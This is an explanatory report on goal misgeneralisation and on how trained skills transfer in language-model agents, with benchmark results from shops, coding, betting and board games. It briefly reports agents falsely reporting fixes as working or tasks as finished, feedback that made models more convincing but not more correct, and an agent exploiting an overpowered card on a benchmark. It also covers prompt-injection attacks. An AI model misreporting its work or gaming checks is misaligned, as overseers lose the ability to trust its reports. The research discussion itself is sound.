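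The failure was harder to fix in a maze, where the agent had learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there in training. It kept relying on location until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area.

### What counts as a wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but gets little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues make "acts capably" precise by comparing two explanations of a rollout τ:

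$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability that a policy pursuing some goal R produces τ, averaged over possible goals with weights η. The second is the probability that an arbitrary policy d with no goal produces τ. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low but the first probability is, on average, higher than the second.

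The researchers calculated both on a small grid. They found a 99.99 percent probability that a policy was goal-directed if it went to where the goal had been in training, and a 7 percent probability for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck from a new starting point. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from behaviour whether a policy is goal-directed.

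In the date bug example, suppose that the bug was in the most recently edited file in every training task. On a new task, the agent skilfully rewrites that file, although the bug is elsewhere, and the tests fail. This is goal misgeneralisation. The tests also fail if the agent can't write working code in an unfamiliar language, but the cause is then a loss of skill. When the reward is badly specified, the unwanted behaviour earns full reward, as the empty export file did. Correcting the reward would fix the empty file but wouldn't stop the other agent from rewriting the wrong file, because its reward was already correct.

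Describing a trained agent as having a single goal can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, and the critic predicted the most reward at the wall where the coin used to be. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. "Move right" describes the agent's behavior better than "reach the wall", but neither describes both the policy and the critic.

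Sparse rewards may encourage such errors. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it delayed opening the last chests to collect keys it couldn't use. The researchers suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn as a goal because the agent picked up keys more often than it opened chests.

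### Whether the training was just too narrow

One might object that these experiments set the agent up to fail, because if the coin is always at the end, nothing in training indicates whether the goal is the coin or the end. Langosco and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of the cases they counted. This is an error only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training didn't show which.

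The training levels varied enough in layout and obstacles for the agent's skill to carry over to new ones, but the coin's position did not vary. Developers can easily vary it once they know that it matters. On a complicated task, they may not know which features have always coincided with success. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two substantially different goals fit the training environment equally well, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The proof does not show how often this happens. The coin experiments don't either, because the researchers built in the coincidence on purpose.

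*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that aims to find the missing variation automatically. It favours training levels where the agent's return falls furthest below the best possible return, which should include levels where the coin is far from the end. This can only work if the level generator sometimes produces such levels.

### The same problems in language models

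Language-model agents also face opponents who look for blind spots. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained attacking and defending models against each other, and the defenders improved fairly steadily at resisting prompt injections on held-out tests. Varied attacks in training therefore help language models too. But passing a held-out test can be easier than resisting a new adversary trained against the finished defender, and adversaries of that kind beat KataGo's defences.

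*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an early case of a model learning the wrong goal. DeepMind's language model Gopher had learned to ask for missing values before working out an arithmetic expression, but it still asked a question when nothing was missing.

More serious cases are hard to classify. If a coding agent reports that a fix works when it doesn't, it may have misgeneralised from tasks where its fixes nearly always worked, or training may have rewarded convincing reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an example of the second, an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right but no better at getting them right. Telling the two apart requires knowing what training rewarded, and outsiders usually don't know that.

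Checking each step may not reveal a wrong goal either, since an agent can edit the wrong file without making a coding error. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for step-by-step grading comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that such grading can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the ring attack, so greater skill alone doesn't prevent these failures. Larger language models may have an advantage because they have been trained on a great deal of text about what people want when they ask for a bug fix, whereas KataGo and the CoinRun agents learned only from their games. That training could rule out many wrong goals before reinforcement learning begins, but experiments on agents trained from scratch can't show how many.

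## How far trained skills transfer in language-model agents

Researchers can measure how much pretraining helps with unfamiliar tasks by training a language model in one environment and testing it in another. If training raises the model's score in the second environment, this is called *transfer*. Small controlled experiments have found modest transfer and some loss of performance. Several larger training runs reportedly produced broader gains, but companies that sell training environments carried out some of them.

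### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. Two are WebShop and ALFWorld, the simulated shop and household described earlier. In SearchQA the agent answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it crafts items from the game Minecraft, and in BabyAI it follows instructions in a small grid world.

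In one study, each environment's tasks were divided into easy and hard according to how often a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at them before training. Training the model only on an environment's easy tasks raised its score on that environment's hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5 in WebShop and from 21.4 to 89.7 in ALFWorld, but only from 10.4 to 21.1 in SearchQA.

Much of what the models learned was probably how to operate the environment. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the smaller model needed an average of 4.2 turns per task, down from 10.8. In shopping, this kind of skill carries over from easy tasks to hard ones because both use the same pages and buttons. It may help less in question answering, where a hard question can depend on a fact that no easy question required.

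### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues then trained a separate model in each environment and tested it in all five. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
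| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, a model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, the averages were 51 and 3.3. Training in other environments raised the BabyAI score by about 11 points on average, did not change the SearchQA score, and slightly lowered the ALFWorld score.

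Xi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the environments' interfaces and the background knowledge they require. WebShop and SearchQA both require good search queries. In WebShop, the untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. The researchers think the model trained on BabyAI came to rely on this list and then chose invalid actions in WebShop, which has none. ALFWorld is hard for a model that hasn't trained on it because every invalid action returns the same message, "Nothing happens." TextCraft and BabyAI require little knowledge of the outside world, which may be why almost any training helped there.

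This explanation fits the examples, but the smaller model's results are harder to reconcile with it. Training in BabyAI raised that model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, even though the training included the same lists of actions. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5, while the larger model's rose slightly. Repeating the BabyAI training without the list would directly test whether the list caused the damage.

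### Training in several environments

If a model picks up a bad habit in one environment, training in another might correct it. Xi and colleagues trained models in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The models usually learned the second environment as well as if they had trained there from the start, and forgot little of the first. A model that moved from WebShop to TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, while its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3.

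The model also carried bad habits from one environment to another. Training in TextCraft had raised its WebShop score to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. Training order also affected scores in environments the model hadn't practised. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it the easier environment to start with.

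Training in the five environments one after another gave about the same final scores as mixing their tasks from the beginning, so both methods seem able to produce one model that handles all five. Since the model had practised in all of them, the comparison can't show how it would do in a sixth. *LatentGym* (2026) gives some further support for mixing. In a testbed where an agent can use what it learned on earlier tasks in a sequence, it reports 19 percent more total reward, on average, from training in several environments than from training in one.

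### Why some environments do more damage

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses in most of their tests. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld. They then applied reinforcement learning in one environment at a time.

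The table compares the environments. The last column averages the change in success rate over the three environments where the model did not train.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Average attempt length | Change elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 steps | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 steps | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 steps | −4.7 points |
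| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 steps | −6.7 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training does less damage when the training task requires the agent to sift through more information and plan further ahead. Realism seems to matter less, since training on an abstract box puzzle preserved more skill than training in a simulated household. But four environments are very few for separating the effects of two properties. The measures are also crude. Attempt length, for example, counts every failure as 50 steps, so it partly measures how often the model fails.

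A better test changes one property and keeps the task the same. In half the training attempts, the researchers added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page in the middle of a household task. This raised the average success rate in environments the agent had not trained in by 1 to 5 points, depending on the training environment and the starting model. The agent may have learned to pick out relevant information instead of relying on the exact layout of the text. However, the extra text mostly just made the drop in performance after reinforcement learning smaller. The model did better in an unpractised environment than it had before reinforcement learning in only one of 15 comparisons.

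The demonstrations also affected transfer. When Liu and colleagues skipped them and trained a model in Sokoban, its WebShop success fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent. With demonstrations, it fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent. The effect was reversed for Sokoban, which the demonstrations did not include. Training in ALFWorld lowered Sokoban success from 14.1 to 9.8 percent in the model that had seen demonstrations but raised it slightly in the model that had not.

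Some of these losses are better described as forgetting than as a failure to transfer. The model without demonstrations almost never succeeded in WebShop until 20 updates there raised its score to 34.4 percent. Its score later fell to 15.0 percent, still well above its original level.

Letting the model reason in text before each action also helped preserve its other skills. A model trained in ALFWorld without this reasoning did slightly better in ALFWorld than one trained with it, but its WebShop success rate was 0.8 percent instead of 15.2 percent. Reasoning didn't help in every case, as a model trained in WebShop without it did better on Sokoban than one trained with it.

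Two other projects with small amounts of training also found little transfer. *State2State* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on SciWorld tasks improved performance in ALFWorld only slightly, although both involve finding and handling objects. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on 400 tool-use examples improved small Qwen2.5 models by up to 17 points on the benchmark they trained on, but by only about one point on average with unfamiliar tools.

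### Learning to use a failed attempt

Ordinary training rewards an agent for succeeding on the current attempt, not for using that attempt to learn how an unfamiliar task works. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, a method that links up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. It can read its earlier attempts and reflections during the next attempt, but its parameters don't change between attempts.

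The training algorithm gives an action credit for later attempts as well as its own:

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here g is the return within one attempt, n is the attempt's number, N is the maximum number of attempts, and γ_traj sets how much a later success counts. Jiang and colleagues usually set γ_traj to 0.6. Suppose the agent's first attempt at the date bug fails but reveals which function causes the crash, and its second attempt passes. If we ignore discounting within an attempt, the actions in the first attempt get a return of 0.6, or 0.36 if only the third attempt passes, whereas they would get nothing under an ordinary outcome reward.

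To test this on unfamiliar work, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on four kinds of ALFWorld task and held out two others. These are the success rates on the held-out kinds:

| Method | Cool an object and put it away | Find two objects and put them away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting, no training | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 81.0% | 50.2% |

Ordinary training already raised scores here by about 15 points on each held-out task. These tasks took place in the same kind of household as the practice tasks, which included heating objects and putting them away. Switching from heating an object to cooling it is a much smaller change than moving from a household to a shop.

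LaMer's advantage comes mainly from retries. In WebShop, it succeeded on the first attempt 67.8 percent of the time, compared with 73.4 percent for the best ordinary method. Within three attempts, its success rate rose to 89.1 percent, while the other method's rose only to 75.2 percent. An agent that gets only one chance may therefore gain nothing from this training. Both methods used the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because it had to run linked attempts one after another.

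### From office work to software

The most striking report of transfer comes from Surge AI, which sells training environments like the ones it tested. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a 122-billion-parameter model, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real code repositories, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. If Surge used the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the model solved about 42 more of them after training, which is unlikely to be chance.

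Surge has published two related experiments. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes training GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks. The tasks were set in Corecraft, a simulated seller of computer parts with more than 2,500 linked records of customers, orders and products. A language model graded each attempt by the share of an expert's criteria it met. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes training the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks.

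The table gives the gains in percentage points. Toolathlon is a benchmark of long tasks across 32 applications, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. Corecraft's τ²-Bench figure covers only the benchmark's retail tasks.

| Training tasks | Held-out tasks of the same kind | Toolathlon | τ²-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer support | +11.4 | +6.8 | +7.4 | – |
| Office work | +17.3 | +9.6 | +5.3 | +5.8 |
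| Coding | – | – | – | +4.7 |

Surge AI argues that the office tasks taught the model to manage a long piece of work by choosing suitable next goals, keeping track of its findings and the original requirements, and checking the result. In one coding task, the untrained model moved some functions and reported the job finished, although other files still referred to the old location. The trained model searched for those references and updated them. In an office task, the untrained model extracted 44 books from a catalogue and reported the list as complete, whereas the trained model compared two views of its catalogue before relying on either.

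These comparisons make the explanation plausible, but Surge chose examples where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, so they can't show how often the same habits accounted for the improvement. Surge also found that the trained model ran tests earlier and more often across SWE-Bench Pro. This is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on selected examples.

Some of the improvement in coding may have come from imitating a teacher's way of working rather than from reinforcement learning. According to Surge AI, the model at first earned any reward on only 16.8 percent of the training tasks, with four attempts at each. The company therefore fine-tuned the model on the teacher's demonstrations, then gave partial credit during reinforcement learning.

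The Toolathlon result is also a less independent test than it looks. The training included no Toolathlon tasks, but Surge named its office collection after the benchmark, and Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues' *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) says that Toolathlon scores influenced the choice of base model and teacher. SWE-Bench Pro is the more informative test because the training tasks did not cover its subject.

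After training in Corecraft, the model also improved elsewhere. Surge credits the environment's quality, variety and realism, but it did not train the same model in a simpler version, so the experiment doesn't show which features were necessary. Liu and colleagues' Sokoban result is a reason to doubt that realism was necessary.

### Why the studies disagree

**What the model can already do.** A large model may fail a task because it missed one requirement, so learning to check its work better can turn many failures into successes. Before training, Kimi K2.7 Code's median failed attempt on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new software features, passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, almost never succeeded in SciWorld, and checking can't make up for not knowing how to do the work. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' small model could combine two ball simulations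 it had practised but couldn't work out a new kind of motion.

*CrossEnv* (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same workflows of up to 14 tool calls. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved on workflows of up to 28 calls over successive training stages, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse on longer tasks late in training.

Larger models don't always transfer more of what they learn. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training two Qwen models on 1,928 tasks in consulting, banking and law, a kind of task Mercor also sells. Both models kept much of their improvement when they had to work through code and files instead of the tools they had practised with, and both improved on a separate benchmark of command-line tasks. The model with 35 billion parameters transferred more than the one with 397 billion. Mercor suggests this is because the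 smaller model had learned to do more of its work by running code, which it could do in all the tests.

**The variety of environments.** Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly trained in one environment at a time, where a habit such as choosing from a list can work on every task. Surge's office tasks covered 27 categories, so a trick that worked with one tool would have earned little. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value of variety by changing the number of environments, tasks or repeated attempts while holding the other two fixed. They fitted the results with

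$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks, D is the quantity they varied, and L∞ is the level that more of it can't improve on. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25 percent of the avoidable loss, compared with 16 percent for tasks and 7 percent for attempts. The order was the same in all 21 settings they tested. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement.

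A new repository, website or app helped more than a new set of tools or a new checking program for an existing one. *Agent-World* (2026) found a similar benefit from variety on a larger scale. As the number of training environments grew from 0 to 1,978, the average score in four test areas rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent, with smaller gains after the first 500.

GLM 4.6 improved on Toolathlon after training in Corecraft, even though Corecraft simulates only one company. Much larger models may need less variety in training than He and colleagues' models, which had at most 14 billion parameters. Alternatively, Corecraft's tasks may differ more from each other than one would expect from a single environment.

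Reports from two AI developers also differ on whether training on coding tasks improves performance on other tasks. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reinforcement learning on a wide range of artificial tasks improved results on three tool-use benchmarks, while training only on code and search did not. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), large-scale training on coding-agent tasks also improved performance in mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks. MiMo's developers had more than 100,000 code tasks, and their environments included web development and terminal work. Either the amount of training or its variety could explain the difference.

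Some tests of transfer are closer to the training tasks than others. Customer support for computer parts has a lot in common with the retail conversations in τ²-Bench. Toolathlon covers more varied subjects but requires the same routine of calling tools, combining records and meeting stated requirements. Xi and colleagues' environments differ in basic matters such as which commands are valid and whether the agent sees a list of them. Such details can affect scores. In Mercor's work, repairing faulty tools and adjusting how the agent used them raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.7 to 28.7 percent before any training. A model can therefore score poorly in a new environment because the interface is awkward, even when it has the skill the task is meant to measure.

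### The missing experiment on frontier models

None of these studies can show how far reinforcement learning transfers in the strongest closed models. The controlled experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, usually trained in far fewer environments. Surge and Mercor used much larger models, but the models' developers had already trained them to use tools or write code, so the Surge and Mercor results measure what one more stage of training added. The office tasks may have improved how the model used coding skills it already had.

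To test transfer directly, a developer would have to leave a whole kind of work, such as accounting, out of a frontier model's reinforcement learning, then compare that model with an otherwise identical one that had practised it. Outsiders can't do this, and without the list of training tasks they can't reliably tell which work a model hasn't practised. The closest test is DeepSeek's comparison of training on varied tasks with training on code and search alone, but it dates from December 2025 and measured only whether skills carried over to other tool-use benchmarks.

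## Tasks that cannot be rerun in a simulator

Some kinds of work are missing from an agent's training because nobody can build a practice version of them. GRPO compares a group of attempts that all begin from the same point. This is easy for software, since developers can discard one container and open an identical one. Resetting a robot's surroundings is harder. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues note in *Persistent Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* that it often takes extensive engineering or manual work after each trial. For a real business, a reset is impossible, since a shop that has been open for six months can't return to its first day.

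A task is *replayable* if developers can reset it to the same start and run many attempts in parallel at low cost. How well an agent can learn a task by reinforcement also depends on whether the result is checkable, whether the world stays the same, whether errors are reversible and how long the result takes. These are rough ratings for four tasks:

| | Fixing a bug | Ordering goods on a live website | Running a shop for a year | Winning an election |
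| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable result | Yes, with tests | Yes, from the order record | Partly: profit is easy to measure, the health of the business less so | Yes, from the vote count |
| Replayable | Yes | Only on a copy of the site | No | No |
| Stable world | Yes, inside the container | Mostly, though stock, prices and page layouts change | No | No, and opponents react |
| Reversible errors | Nearly always | Often, by cancelling or returning | Some | Few |
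| Time to result | Minutes to hours | Minutes, or days if delivery counts | A year, with daily sales figures | Months to years, with polls |

An election is the hardest of the four to practise, even though its result is clearer than that of most bug fixes, whose tests can miss a mistake. Suppose a campaign tactic raises a candidate's chance of winning from 45 to 55 percent. The agent needs results from about 400 campaigns, half with the tactic and half without, for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Developers can run 400 attempts at a bug in a few hours. The United States holds 435 House races every two years, but each has different voters and candidates, and opponents may have copied the tactic by the next election.

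When a task can't be rerun in a simulator, rare rewards and unfamiliar situations make each other harder to handle. Developers can't collect enough attempts at the task to train the agent on it, so they have to train it on other tasks and hope that its skills transfer. If they don't, the usual fix is to add the failed task to the training set, which is impossible here. A long task also becomes less familiar as it goes on. After months of running a shop, the agent faces a combination of stock, debts and reputation that resulted from hundreds of its own decisions and that no training task contained. If it has signed a ten-year lease on the wrong building, it can't undo the mistake the way it could undo a bad edit to a file.

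The shop produces sales figures every day, so its rewards need not be sparse. But daily sales are a badly specified reward, because an agent can raise them by selling everything below cost.

### Patel's argument from computer use

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that whether a task can be replayed matters as much as whether its result can be checked. Patel calls replayable tasks *grindable*, meaning that a thousand agents can work on the same problem at once, each with its own identical copy.

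Patel's main evidence was slow progress in computer use, which means operating ordinary programs and websites through the screen. Success is easy to check, for example by seeing whether the right item was ordered. Yet models had improved much faster at coding and mathematics. Patel attributed this to the fact that a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout without Amazon detecting and blocking them. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack instead, but at the time this took a lot of manual work.

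Patel acknowledges other possible causes of the slow progress. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. The slow progress is therefore consistent with the argument but does not show that replayability is the reason.

AI systems have since become better at using computers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. Astra still fails more than a quarter of these tasks, though it scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so these scores don't show which field is advancing faster. Patel expected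 rapid progress once AI systems could build accurate copies of websites themselves, but the scores don't show whether such copies produced Astra's gain.

Patel's larger concern is work that a copied website can't simulate, such as building a business, winning court cases or helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed. According to Patel, AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills that carry over to this kind of work. Patel calls it an open question whether this will happen, but sees a hint that transfer is limited. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that models may get worse when they run with a longer context than they trained with. His remark is weak evidence about tasks like building a business, as Patel partly concedes, and Kim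 and colleagues found that models trained on short versions of a puzzle could often handle longer ones.

### Walking and hammering

Timothy B. Lee (2026) makes a similar argument using robotics in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*. According to Lee, the company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because a hammer, unlike a floor, shifts in response to the robot. A small error in the simulated friction can teach a technique that fails with a real hammer. Roboticists call this loss of performance the *sim-to-real gap*.

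Lee illustrates hammering with a 2017 clip in which a policy trained only by trial and error grips a hammer awkwardly. Because that hand is also simulated, the clip shows the limits of learning without demonstrations, and the case for a sim-to-real gap depends on the argument about friction.

Lee considers the gap between training and real use very small for Go, programming and mathematics. A Python program runs by the same rules in both, and mathematicians are likely to accept a proof that the proof checker Lean has accepted. Most office work also happens on a computer, but much of it depends on how other people respond, which Lee thinks is almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore doesn't expect AI to disrupt most other professions on a massive scale in 2027 or 2028.

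Surge AI's transfer experiments are a partial reply, since practice on simulated office tasks improved a model's work on real code repositories. But Surge AI didn't test the model on live customers or colleagues. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Lee would predict this result, but an agent can fall short of an employee for many reasons besides a poor simulation.

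### A season of bets

Developers can use a record of the past as a simulator if the agent's actions wouldn't have changed what happened. For example, a small bet on a football match doesn't affect the score or, in practice, the odds, so an agent can replay an old season one matchday at a time.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, did this with the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, which had 120 matchdays. Before each one, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds. It can write programs to predict the results from data going back to 1993, and it must place at least one bet. Afterwards it receives the results and new player statistics. Its reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of its money W:

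$$r_t = \log \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}$$

The agent receives a reward after every matchday, and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth. Feedback is therefore frequent, and the difficulty comes from noise and a changing league.

To maximise long-run growth, a bettor who thinks a bet will win with probability p, and would gain r pounds for each pound staked, should stake the fraction

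$$f^* = \frac{rp - (1-p)}{r}$$

of the money available. This is the *Kelly criterion*. If a bettor stakes this way at fair odds, the expected growth is

$$g = D_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q) - D_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

where p* is the true set of probabilities, q is the market's, p is the bettor's, and D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The money grows only if the bettor's estimates are closer to the truth than the market's.

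Overconfident bettors lose money by staking too much. If an even-money bet has a true chance of 50 percent, a bettor who believes the chance is 55 percent stakes 10 percent of their remaining money each time, and typically loses 45 percent of their starting money over 120 bets. A bettor who believes the chance is 60 percent stakes 20 percent each time and typically loses 91 percent. The bookmakers in KellyBench also keep a margin of around 5.3 percent.

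Each of five models played the season five times:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. Beating a bookmaker is difficult for people too, so a loss alone doesn't show much. But the agents, which each started with £220, could have bet just a penny every matchday. They would then have lost at most £1.20, or about half a percent, which is less than any of the five average losses. In one run, GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets after concluding that it had no advantage over the market.

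The clearest failures involved unfamiliar teams. Luton Town had last played in the top division in 1992, so the league data contained none of its matches. One GLM-5 agent noticed this on the first matchday and wrote a rule to skip Luton, but kept betting on the two other newly promoted teams. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for promoted teams. Other agents made good plans but didn't carry them out. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function, never managed to call it when betting, and then accidentally staked 98 percent of its remaining money on one match. In eight runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended.

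Runs in which the agent kept updating its methods lost 11.1 percent on average, while runs in which it changed nothing lost 70.0 percent. At least some of the adaptive runs came from the two strongest models, so adapting may not have caused the whole difference. Claude Opus 4.6's results did not improve with a library of more than 30 research papers or with a different agent program, each tested in three runs.

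All five models are older than the Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 series, so the scores show how models performed in spring 2026. Replaying past events is also a problem with newer models, because their training data may include the results. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but then relied on its statistical model instead. Grady and colleagues saw no sign that agents exploited such recall, but they plan to run a live version once models start to do well.

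### Practice at an unfamiliar board game

People get better at an unfamiliar job with practice, but an agent with fixed parameters can do so only by using its notes and the text in its context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., June 2026) stated that no high-quality benchmark existed for learning from a sequence of experiences. In July 2026, Epoch AI published EBR-bench, which uses the obscure card-based board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Because the game can be replayed, the benchmark isolates an agent's ability to learn from its own attempts without further training.

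Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a first version of the test, in which an agent played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times. Each game takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. The agent had the rulebook, could keep notes, and knew that only the last fifth of its games would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games, and all met far fewer objectives than an expert, who met 20.

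The agents made poor use of their practice. Each model played at least half of its practice games with just one of the 32 basic types of deck. The agents also kept losing cards to "fatigue", the game's version of damage. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

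This result soon went out of date. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players bypass much of the strategy that the benchmark was meant to test. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, frontier models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. The human scores come from 13 people who played under similar conditions for up to 60 hours.

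A model may score high because it played well from the start, so Epoch AI measures learning by comparing the better of an agent's last two games out of ten with its result when it gets only two games. In July, the ten-game result was the same or lower. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other frontier models gained between 2 and 3. Going from 10 games to 18 added little. Outside auditors argued that the note-taking setup holds the models back, and Epoch AI agrees that the benchmark probably understates how much they could learn.

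Other tests also show agents learning within a task. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* gives agents long tasks with feedback along the way, and estimates that frontier models' speed of learning from this feedback doubles roughly every three months. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that agents can't learn on the job, at least where the rules stay the same and feedback is plentiful.

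### Sessions that never reset

In most benchmarks, each task begins with a clean set of files and an empty conversation, but an agent running a shop would keep the same files and conversation for months. *No Reset*, a 2026 paper by Romain Froger and colleagues, tests agents under these conditions by turning two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, files and memory carry over. Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable as material accumulated, and that training on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task they hadn't trained on. Voss doesn't report how large either effect was.

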